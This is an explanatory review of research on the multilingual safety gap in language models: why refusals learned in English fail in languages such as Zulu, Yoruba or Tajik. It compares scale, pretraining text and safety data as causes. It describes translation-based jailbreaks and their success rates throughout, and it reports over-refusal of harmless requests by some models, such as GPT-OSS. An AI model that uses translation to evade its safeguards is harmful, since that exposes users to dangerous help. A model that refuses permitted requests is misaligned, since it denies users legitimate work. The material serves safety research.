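# Do Multilingual Safety Gaps in Language Models Come from Model Scale or from Missing Language-Specific Data?

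## What the multilingual safety gap is and what might cause it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, self-harm and similar things. A model that refuses such a request in English will often answer the same request written in Zulu, Bengali or Tajik. The multilingual safety gap is the difference in how often a model gives unsafe answers to requests with the same meaning in two languages, one of which is usually English.

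Researchers have measured the gap since 2023 and still disagree about its cause. If the gap closes as models grow, speakers of Yoruba or Khmer will get the protection that English speakers have without anyone working specifically on their languages. If it comes from missing data, somebody has to gather that data, and they will need to know whether ordinary text in the language or examples of refusals are missing.

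### How a model comes to refuse

A language model learns language during pretraining. A developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers, usually billions, that determine its output). This text contains a great deal of English and very little Sinhala. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently refuse harmful requests.

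Models learn to refuse in a later stage, safety training. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or they collect preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to imitate those judgements, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Testers called red teams then try to provoke unsafe answers so that developers can fix the failures. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, describe this combination as the usual approach and add that almost all of the testing has been in English.

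Suppose, to simplify, that every harmful request in the safety training is in English. The model might learn to refuse because of what the requests ask for, in which case it should also refuse a Swahili request with the same content. When behaviour learned in one language carries over to another like this, it is called cross-lingual transfer. But the model might also learn to refuse partly because of how harmful requests look in English, and then it would not refuse the Swahili version. English examples are equally consistent with both possibilities, so they don't determine which one the model learns. Even a model that learns to refuse based on content may have read so little Swahili that it connects the request only loosely with the English ideas it learned to refuse.

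In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the safety gap to pretraining giving a model ability in many languages that safety training fails to regulate outside English.

### The first measurements

Two groups published measurements of the gap in October 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages. They gave these to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English, and had people label each answer as an unsafe response, a refusal or unclear. In English, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to just under 1% of the instructions. The headline figure for low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, was 79%.

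That 79% pools four languages and counts an instruction if GPT-4 answered unsafely in at least one of them. The separate rates were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, which average 35%. GPT-4 therefore had four chances to fail on each instruction in the low-resource group, but only one in English. Yong and colleagues are open about this, and their reason is that an attacker can try several languages and keep whichever works. The 79% is a sensible figure for studying attackers, but the 16% is the one to use for how well GPT-4 protected a Guarani speaker.

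Some later work overlooks the distinction between pooled and single-language figures. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, compares the 79% with a figure of under 15% for high-resource languages, but the second figure is for languages taken one at a time. Pooled in the same way as the 79%, the high-resource group comes to 11% and a middle group to 22%, so the contrast is still large.

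Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, which they grouped by resource level: high (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and low (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The average shares of unsafe answers in each group were as follows.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
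| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

This is the source of the often-repeated finding that low-resource languages produce about three times as many harmful answers as high-resource languages other than English. Compared with English, the multiple would be about 24 for ChatGPT and 11 for GPT-4.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. Bengali, at 28%, contributes most to ChatGPT's low-resource figure. Swahili's rate was 7.94%, the same as that of Vietnamese, a high-resource language, and well below Thai's 18%. The trend across groups is clear, but individual languages follow it only loosely, and an explanation based only on the amount of text would have to account for Swahili's low rate. When the researchers added a known instruction for defeating safeguards, the trend nearly disappeared, and ChatGPT answered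 unsafely about 80% of the time at every resource level.

The two studies agree fairly well on the languages they both tested, even though they used different prompts. Both tested the same version of GPT-4 and found unsafe answers to about 13% of requests in Bengali and 3% to 4% in Arabic. For Thai, one found 10% and the other 5%. Neither could explain why the rates differed between languages. Yong and colleagues wrote that their results show how translation gets past the safeguards but not why, because OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

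Those numbers come from older models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone no longer works well for bypassing the safeguards of the models it covered, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. But the gap persists in some models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. An automatic judge counted it as complying with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92% in Tajik.

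### A field that works in English

Both of the 2023 papers attributed the gap, at least in part, to safety researchers' focus on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) later measured this focus in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They collected nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024, excluded the 28% unrelated to safety, and recorded which languages the rest studied. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, even though work on other languages also grew. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Half of the English-only papers did not specify which language they studied.

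Safety datasets also skew toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a count by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 contained only English.

Papers and public datasets show only indirectly what companies put into their own safety training. The 2025 survey offers a closer measure, based on the system reports available for 24 top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty of these models had wide multilingual support, but only five had reports that described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

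### Difference or ratio

Researchers can measure the gap as a difference or a ratio, and the two can give opposite answers. Both use *u*(L), the share of harmful requests in language L that a model answers unsafely, which many papers call the attack success rate. The difference is *u*(L) − *u*(English), in percentage points, which is how Anyanwu and colleagues define the gap. The ratio is *u*(L) ÷ *u*(English). "Three times as many" is a ratio of this kind, with high-resource languages in place of English.

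As models get larger, the safety gap between languages can shrink when measured as a difference in unsafe-response rates but grow when measured as a ratio. Suppose a small model gives unsafe answers to 40% of harmful requests in a low-resource language and 20% in English, while a larger model does so for 15% and 3%. The difference falls from 20 points to 12, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5. Two researchers using the same data could therefore disagree about whether the gap shrinks with model size.

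Both measures are valid. The difference is the number of extra unsafe answers per hundred harmful requests, which is close to what a speaker of the language would care about. The ratio better indicates whether safety improves equally across languages. In the example, the larger model gave 85% fewer unsafe answers than the smaller one in English, but only about 63% fewer in the other language.

The ratio has two weaknesses, however. First, it depends on whether one counts failures or successes. If one counts safe answers, the small model has 60% against 80% and the large one 85% against 97%, so the ratio rises from 0.75 to about 0.88 and the gap seems to narrow. The difference is the same size either way. Second, the ratio is unstable when the English rate is close to zero, as it was in 2023. ChatGPT's English rate of 0.63% in the study by Deng and colleagues amounts to 2 unsafe answers out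 of 315. One more unsafe answer in English would have cut the ratio between low-resource languages and English from about 24 to about 16. A claim that the gap has grown or shrunk is therefore hard to judge without the two underlying rates.

### What counts as low-resource

The other half of the comparison, "low-resource" languages, is also loosely defined. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 language-technology papers that use the term and found little agreement on what it means. Some papers used it to mean a lack of data, some a lack of software tools, trained researchers or speakers, and some the political and economic history that left a language without any of these. Data was the most common criterion, but papers differed on what kind of data they meant.

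Safety researchers mostly use one of two rules to classify languages by how much data they have. The first is a six-class scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which runs from 0, the "Left-Behinds", to 5, the "Winners", according to how much raw text and labelled data (text annotated for some task) a language has. The second is a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses this share as a stand-in because developers seldom disclose their pretraining data.

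| Study | How it draws the line | Languages it calls low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, 2023 | Classes 0 to 2 on the six-class scale | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani |
| Deng and colleagues | Under 0.1% of Common Crawl | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
| Aziz and colleagues | Under 0.1% of Common Crawl | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | A split among twelve European languages | Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Latvian |

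Polish is low-resource in the last row, but Aziz and colleagues list it as high-resource, along with English and German. Deng and colleagues classify Bengali as low-resource, but it is mid-resource on the six-class scale. Hindi is medium-resource in one of the 2023 studies and high-resource in the other. These differences are a serious problem for the question of causes, because one paper may report that low-resource languages such as Slovenian have caught up, and another that low-resource languages such as Yoruba lag far behind, without the two results conflicting.

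The number of speakers is also a poor guide to a language's resource class. In Ivanova's comparison, Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Polish has 40 million and is in class 4. Tajik has roughly eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, but both are in class 1. Bengali, the language in which ChatGPT did worst in 2023, has about 285 million speakers. "Low-resource" describes how little of a language is on the web and in datasets, and many low-resource languages have large numbers of speakers.

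### Three candidate causes

Explanations of the gap fall into three groups. They differ in what they predict will happen when a developer changes only one thing about a model.

The most hopeful explanation is scale, or general competence. Model scale means the number of parameters, and larger models tend to do more with the same text. On this view, a weak model fails to refuse in Khmer because it understands Khmer poorly, and a stronger model would recognize the request as the same one it refuses in English. If so, the gap should narrow as models grow, even with no new Khmer text and no Khmer refusals in training. But a model also needs some competence in a language to give a harmful answer, and Yong and colleagues thought researchers had underestimated how much GPT-4 already had in low-resource languages. The gap could therefore open as a model starts to cope with a language and close only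 later, so a study that compares two sizes might find the gap either growing or shrinking with scale.

The second explanation is that the model saw too little text in the language during pretraining. On this view, making the model larger cannot compensate for the missing text. An experiment could test this by adding ordinary Khmer text, such as news and encyclopaedia articles with no refusals in them, while keeping the model's size and English safety training the same. If the explanation is right, the safety gap should shrink. It also implies that safety examples in a language will do little good if the model can barely understand that language.

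The third view is that models lack safety data in the language itself, such as harmful requests with refusals, or preferences between answers, in Khmer. A model might then read a language well and still answer harmful requests in it because nobody trained it not to. A larger model or more ordinary text would not close such a gap, but a modest set of Khmer safety examples should close it at any model size. Deng and colleagues leaned toward this view, since they proposed fine-tuning on safety examples translated into each language. Their Vietnamese result fits it too. Vietnamese has plenty of text by their standard, yet ChatGPT gave unsafe answers in it about twelve times as often as in English. But Vietnamese still has much less text than English, so the result also fits the second view.

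The three explanations are compatible. Safety examples might work only once a model has been trained on enough text in the language, and a larger model might need less of both kinds of data. The systematic review by Lemofouet and colleagues lists uneven pretraining coverage, a shortage of native-language preference data, and poor transfer of what the model has learned about safety among the drivers of the gap, but it does not list insufficient scale.

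Most of the available evidence compares models that companies have released, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. GPT-4 gave fewer unsafe answers in low-resource languages than ChatGPT did (10% against 15%). GPT-4 was more capable, but it may also have been trained on more text in those languages or had better safety training, and outsiders do not know which. Larger models usually get more text, more compute and more careful safety work than smaller ones, so unsafe answers should drop from one release to the next under any of the three explanations.

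Even comparing two sizes of model from one family can mislead about how size affects safety. Anyanwu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) on harmful requests in Yoruba. The smaller model gave unsafe answers to 11% of the requests and the larger to 31%. But native speakers judged that the smaller model had understood only 8% of the requests, against 31% for the larger, so much of its apparent safety came from not understanding them. The two models also come from different releases, so size was probably not the only difference between them.

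Comparing languages within a single model avoids that problem but introduces another, because a language that is rare on the web is usually also rare in safety datasets and less likely to have been tested by red teams. Deng and colleagues reported that unsafe answers rise as a language's share of Common Crawl falls, but missing text and missing safety data would both produce that pattern. Separating the two explanations requires models that differ in only one respect, which developers rarely release.

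## The view that larger and more capable models close the gap

The argument for scale starts from how a model with English safety training refuses a request in another language. It has to understand the request and represent it internally in much the same way as the English version, because safety training has tied refusals to the English version. A small model can fail at either step. It might misread a Yoruba request, or it might understand the request well enough to answer it but represent it too differently from English to trigger a refusal. A larger model should understand Yoruba better and be more likely to represent an idea in one form shared by all its languages, instead of learning the idea separately in each. English safety training would then apply to Yoruba requests too.

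Some findings fit this account. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that translation and other English-based processing helped smaller models but did little for Llama models with 70 billion parameters, as one would expect if the larger models already connect other languages to English internally. When Anyanwu and colleagues compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to treating the three languages alike. Its rate of unsafe answers was 7 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English and 1 point lower in Pidgin. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) also list general capability among the factors that help safety carry over between languages, though they expect this benefit to fade for languages with extremely little text.

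"Scale" can mean the number of parameters or general capability, and a developer can improve capability without adding parameters. If the gap depends on the number of parameters, the larger of two models from the same release should have the smaller gap. If it depends on capability, the gap should shrink whenever a model gets better at language and reasoning, however the developer improves it.

### Models as judges of African-language conversations

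In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) proposed that scale serves as a "multilingual safety buffer". They tested 15 models in ten African languages. Experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written questions meant to provoke bad answers, and GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which an assistant follows the rules and another in which it breaks them. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages.

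UbuntuGuard tests models as judges of policy violations, not as chat assistants. The tested model reads the rules and a conversation, then decides whether the assistant broke a rule. This bears on the first step of the scale argument, which is understanding. A model could do well on UbuntuGuard and still answer a harmful request in Hausa.

Abdullahi and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of the content it flags that is actually a violation. These are the scores for the model families they tested at two sizes and for the largest model.

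| Model | Parameters | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | African-language conversation and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.1 | 8 billion | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-3.1 | 32 billion | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
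| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 671 billion | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The larger Llama and Qwen models score higher than the smaller ones, although Qwen gains less than 2 points when everything is in an African language. But OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model scores 11 points below the 20-billion one, and the larger of the safeguard versions, which OpenAI tuned for judging safety, scores 26 points below the smaller. DeepSeek-3.1 has the highest score, but the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard is only 2.3 points behind with about a thirtieth of the parameters. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to apply whatever rules it receives, scores 75.4, above the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

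Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety tuning made the largest safeguard model fit English patterns too closely. That might explain why it scores below the ordinary 120-billion-parameter model, but not why that model scores below the ordinary 20-billion-parameter one.

In all four pairs, the larger model compares better with the smaller one when the rules stay in English and only the conversation is in an African language. In that setting, the larger Qwen scores 12 points higher than the smaller one, and the larger gpt-oss scores only 1 point lower. Size seems to help a model follow a conversation in Zulu or Ewe as long as it has English instructions to judge by. Bad machine translation of the rules might contribute to this difference, but the small and large models read the same translations.

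Error rates also varied by language. When everything was translated, the models misjudged 44% of cases in Nyanja, 42% in Luganda, 32% in Zulu and 24% in Swahili. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that scale cannot fully replace safety data written by local experts.

The two worst rates are unreliable, however. The test has only 39 cases in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda, compared with 435 in Swahili. The translated rules also scored much lower on an automatic check in Nyanja (49% on average) and Luganda (62%) than in Swahili (93%). The researchers dropped every case that scored below 70%, but some of the errors in Nyanja and Luganda may still come from the translations.

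### Size and generation in the Qwen vision-language models

Testing whether larger models refuse more evenly requires giving them harmful requests, as *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does with models that take images as well as text. It contains 100,440 harmful image-question pairs in ten languages. The harm is mainly in the text in about half of the pairs and mainly in the image in the rest.

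The study counts English and Chinese as high-resource and compares them with Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. None of those eight is a very low-resource language, so the study covers the better-resourced end of the range and provides no direct evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

Unsafe answers became rarer with size. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL series, attack success fell from 54.79% at 3 billion parameters to 38.21% at 7 billion, averaged over all languages and both kinds of pair. But English and Chinese improved more than the other languages. Shi and colleagues calculated the percentage by which unsafe answers fell from the smaller model to the larger one. This reduction was greater in English and Chinese by 3.65 percentage points in the Qwen2 generation, 6.07 in Qwen2.5 and 13.45 in Qwen3. When a second model judged the answers, the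 differences were 1.07, 6.60 and 5.49 points, so English and Chinese still improved more in every generation, but their advantage did not grow steadily. Because these are relative reductions, they show that the ratio of the other languages' unsafe-answer rate to that of English and Chinese rose with size. The difference between the two rates in percentage points may still have shrunk.

Shi and colleagues report each group's unsafe rates for harm in the text. The table lists their results for two larger models alongside the averages for the small ones.

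| Models | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 and 7 billion | 67.77% | 70.27% | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 7 billion | 49.65% | 56.64% | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 23.67% | 26.50% | 2.8 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2, 4 and 8 billion | 23.79% | 35.70% | 11.9 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 14.33% | 34.67% | 20.3 | 2.42 |

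Shi and colleagues emphasise that the gap grew from 2.5 to 7.0 to 11.9 points over three generations of small models, and attribute this to scaling and upgrades together. Size can explain hardly any of this growth, because the models they averaged stayed about the same size across the generations, at roughly 4.5, 5 and 4.7 billion parameters. The cause must be something else Alibaba changed between releases, such as the training text or the safety training.

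The two larger models are a better test of size, and their results conflict. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has less than half the unsafe rate of the smaller Qwen2.5 models in both language groups, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.8. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improves on the smaller Qwen3 models by 9 points in English and Chinese but by only 1 point in the other languages, so the gap widens to 20 points. Whether extra parameters help the other languages seems to depend on how the developer trained that generation of models.

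### When better understanding produces more unsafe answers

The results were different when the harm was in the image. Qwen2-VL looked safer outside English and Chinese, giving unsafe answers to 36% of these requests, compared with 44% in English and Chinese. For Qwen3-VL, the order was reversed, at 30% in other languages and 26% in English and Chinese. Shi and colleagues think that models often misread the image, or fail to connect it with the question, in languages they know less well, and so give harmless answers that miss the point. The researchers expect these risks to surface as models improve.

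Small text-only models show something similar. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters refused harmful role-play prompts more often in Bengali than in English, by 41 and 28 points. When they did answer, their answers were less harmful outside English. The paper attributes this to the models being less able to follow a long role-play in other languages, not to safer behavior.

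In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, the model Aya 101 had an unsafe rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

Making models larger and more capable may therefore widen the gap before narrowing it, so supporters of the scale view need to specify how capable a model must be before the gap starts to close. The evidence so far does not establish this threshold.

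### Eight open models in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested models in languages with much less text, including Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu and Maltese. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and used a language model to produce variants of each in 60 languages. They also wrote harmless requests in nearly the same words to measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses requests it should answer. The table lists the models by size.

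| Model | Parameters | Unsafe, English originals | Unsafe, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 billion | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus v1.5 | 8 billion | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
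| Apertus | 70 billion | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

The larger models in this comparison are not consistently safer. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 are close in size, yet their unsafe rates on translated requests are 0.4%, 4.2% and 13.7%. The two models with 70 billion parameters rank fifth and seventh out of eight in safety. A second set of 500 requests in 44 languages gave a similar ranking, with Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS again the safest and the larger Apertus the least safe.

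The gap between English and the other languages does not follow model size either. Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the English originals and had the widest gap, while Llama was less safe in English than in translation. These differences are approximate because the English results come from the original wording of 200 requests, while the translated results come from hundreds of reworded variants of each.

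Over-refusal makes some of the low rates less impressive. GPT-OSS refused nearly a third of the harmless requests, and a model that refuses that readily will also refuse most harmful ones, whatever the language. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a comparison of three models in six languages, also found GPT-OSS the most cautious and inclined to refuse too much. The true over-refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than the table shows, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample that Neuwinger and colleagues asked them to check.

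Qwen3.5 is the best evidence that greater capability closes the gap. It gave unsafe answers to 0.7% of requests in Yoruba, 0.8% in Hausa and 1.2% in Zulu, and it refused under 3% of the harmless requests in each language. Ivanova found that an earlier Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of requests in Yoruba, though with different requests and a different judge.

A separate experiment in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) supports the contrast with Gemma. Ten models received harmful requests in seven languages, along with a tool they could call. When Qwen3.5 responded without calling the tool, it always refused, so its good record there did not come from confused answers. Gemma 4 gave harmful answers in up to 24.5% of such cases, with the highest rate in Igbo.

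So a model with 27 billion parameters can almost eliminate the gap, even in languages with little text. It is much harder to tell whether general competence is the cause, because Alibaba may have trained it on safety examples in many languages, which would produce the same results.

The rates for African languages also depend on an imperfect judge. Neuwinger and colleagues graded the answers with gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whose score in Abdullahi and colleagues' test fell to 81.5 when the conversations were in African languages and the rules were in English. The main findings held when judges from another model family graded a sample of 5,000 answers.

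### What changed between the Apertus models

The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, belong to the same release, so they come closer than most pairs to differing only in size. Both gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the English originals. On translated requests, the rate rose to 10.1% for the smaller model and 13.0% for the larger one, a gap of 1.6 points for the smaller and 4.5 for the larger. The larger model also had the wider gap on the second set of requests, at 11.0 points compared with 6.2.

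The larger model was not worse on every kind of request. Its rate was higher than the smaller model's on cybercrime (24.9% against 8.8%) but lower on misinformation (11.6% against 25.1%). Writing working attack code takes skill that the smaller model may lack, whereas almost any model can write a false news story. So part of the larger model's higher rate may reflect greater ability, as with the image requests above.

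The larger model did much worse in Hungarian (24.0% against 10.4%) and Croatian (21.5% against 11.2%) but slightly better in Hausa and Zulu, so its extra failures were also not in the languages with the least text. When Neuwinger and colleagues put local people, groups and places into the requests, the larger model had the lower failure rate, 6.0% against 12.2%. This pair of models does not support the claim that more parameters narrow the gap, but the reversal makes it only weak evidence for the opposite claim.

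The other comparison holds size fixed. Apertus v1.5 has 8 billion parameters, like the first version, but is more capable. It scores 70.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up from 61.6, and 80.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, up from 63.3. Its average unsafe rate on translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%. The averages alone seem to support the capability version of the scale view, but the results for individual languages look different.

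| Language | Unsafe, Apertus 8B | Unsafe, Apertus v1.5 8B | Over-refusal, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7.7% | 0.1% | 36.0% |
| Swahili | 17.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Zulu | 7.7% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Hausa | 10.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Yoruba | 9.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In Zulu, Hausa and Yoruba, the newer model is less safe than the older one. This decline does not show in the average because about two-thirds of the 60 languages are European and only five come from sub-Saharan Africa.

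The newer model refuses a third of the harmless requests in English and more than a third in German, but none in Hausa. This suggests that it learned to refuse much more readily, and that the change carried over to German, partly to Swahili, and hardly at all to Hausa. If general competence were enough to spread refusals across languages, a model that had improved this much should have made at least some progress in Hausa. A supporter of the scale view could fairly reply that the model's Hausa may not have improved along with its English test scores, but this would explain the gap by the model's knowledge of one language rather than by its general ability.

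### Results from the leading companies

If the scale view is right, the most capable models should show the smallest gaps, but their developers publish little that would test this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without added instructions, the model gave safe answers to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. These figures pool the seven languages, so readers cannot use them to calculate a gap between languages.

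*Section 8*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages, as the scale view predicts. But all seven have a good deal of text, so we can infer little from this result about Igbo or Tajik.

Google's Gemini 3 did less well in the image-and-text test by Shi and colleagues. When the harm was in the text, it gave unsafe answers to 14.67% of requests in English and Chinese and 28.08% in the other eight languages. Those eight include Japanese, German and Spanish, so a leading model had a gap of 13 points even among languages with plenty of text. The tests differ too much to compare Google's model with Anthropic's, but the Gemini result suggests that capability alone has not yet solved the problem for major languages.

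Greater capability has not reliably made Anthropic's models safer overall, either. Fable 5.1 outperforms its predecessor, Fable 5, on most tests of ability, but without added instructions it gave a smaller share of safe answers (94.67% against 96.94%). Anthropic traced most of Fable 5.1's shortfall relative to another recent model, Claude Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request in these questions but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm, which strict grading counted as unsafe.

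On Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation, Fable 5.1 gave safe answers 99.53% of the time. The instructions reduced unsafe answers by about 90% without changing the model's size or its knowledge of the seven languages.

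## The view that missing pretraining text is the bottleneck

Apertus v1.5 did not become safer in Hausa, possibly because its pretraining data included too little Hausa text, which would fit the pretraining view. If so, even refusal examples in Hausa would have done little to make it safer.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) made the first experimental case for this view. They trained models themselves, so they could measure the gap before and after safety training. They mainly studied Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, so the results are dated, but the review by Lemofouet and colleagues still cites them when it links the gap to pretraining.

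### Harmful answers and irrelevant answers

A model that knows little Igbo may respond to a harmful request with nonsense, which is neither help nor a refusal. Shen and colleagues therefore sorted answers into harmful ones, refusals and irrelevant ones, and defined two measures:

- Harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + refusals)
- Following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

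Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and gives 30 harmful answers, 10 refusals and 60 irrelevant answers. Its harmful rate is 75% (30 of the 40 relevant responses) and its following rate is 40% (40 of the 100 requests). Multiplying the two gives 30%, the share of all requests that it answered unsafely, which is the usual attack success rate. The harmful rate is useful for studying causes because it excludes irrelevant answers and shows how often a model refuses when it has understood the request. But it can be high even for a model that rarely gives harmful answers.

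Shen and colleagues first applied these measures to GPT-4. In nine high-resource languages other than English, its harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and its following rate was at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, its harmful rate ranged from 25% in Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and its following rate ranged from 65% to 82%. Newer models do much better. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of translated requests, with a high of 17.4% in Zulu.

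### A gap that opened during safety training

OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained GPT-4, so Shen and colleagues turned to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta had released with and without safety training. They took the version without safety training and a public English dataset of human preferences between answers, and machine-translated the safety examples so that each language had a similar amount. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba (a Bantu language of Kenya), Mongolian and Urdu.

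The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the good answers, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 judged the results after they were machine-translated into English. The table also includes Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The last column multiplies the two rates for each language and averages the products.

| Llama 2 version | Language group | Harmful rate | Following rate | Unsafe share of all requests |
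|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | High-resource | 77.4% | 33.0% | 25.3% |
| | Low-resource | 80.4% | 24.8% | 19.9% |
| After fine-tuning | High-resource | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.8% |
| | Low-resource | 70.6% | 28.2% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | High-resource | 66.0% | 33.8% | 22.3% |
| | Low-resource | 78.0% | 23.6% | 18.5% |
| Meta's chat version | High-resource | 35.6% | 90.8% | 32.4% |
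| | Low-resource | 57.0% | 36.8% | 20.9% |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, with a gap of 3 points. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 13.2 points because it worked better in high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues rule out pretraining as the direct cause because most of the gap appeared after it. They also rule out a shortage of safety examples in some languages, because the safety data were balanced. They conclude that the model could not learn as much from the low-resource examples because it had seen too little text in those languages during pretraining.

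Training on safety examples in English alone halved the English harmful rate, from 86% to 43%, but the low-resource average stayed at about 80%. Training on examples in Kamba alone barely changed the Kamba rate, which was 74% before and 75% after. The Kamba result is the most direct evidence for the pretraining view, because a model that only lacked safety data in Kamba should have improved when it got some.

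The paper is inconsistent about the size of some improvements. For example, one table lists a drop of 23.0 points for fine-tuning in high-resource languages, but the rates beside it differ by 20.0. The text reports a drop of under 7 points for low-resource languages, but the rates differ by 9.8. The rates are more reliable because they match the results for individual languages.

### The reward model that could not tell answers apart

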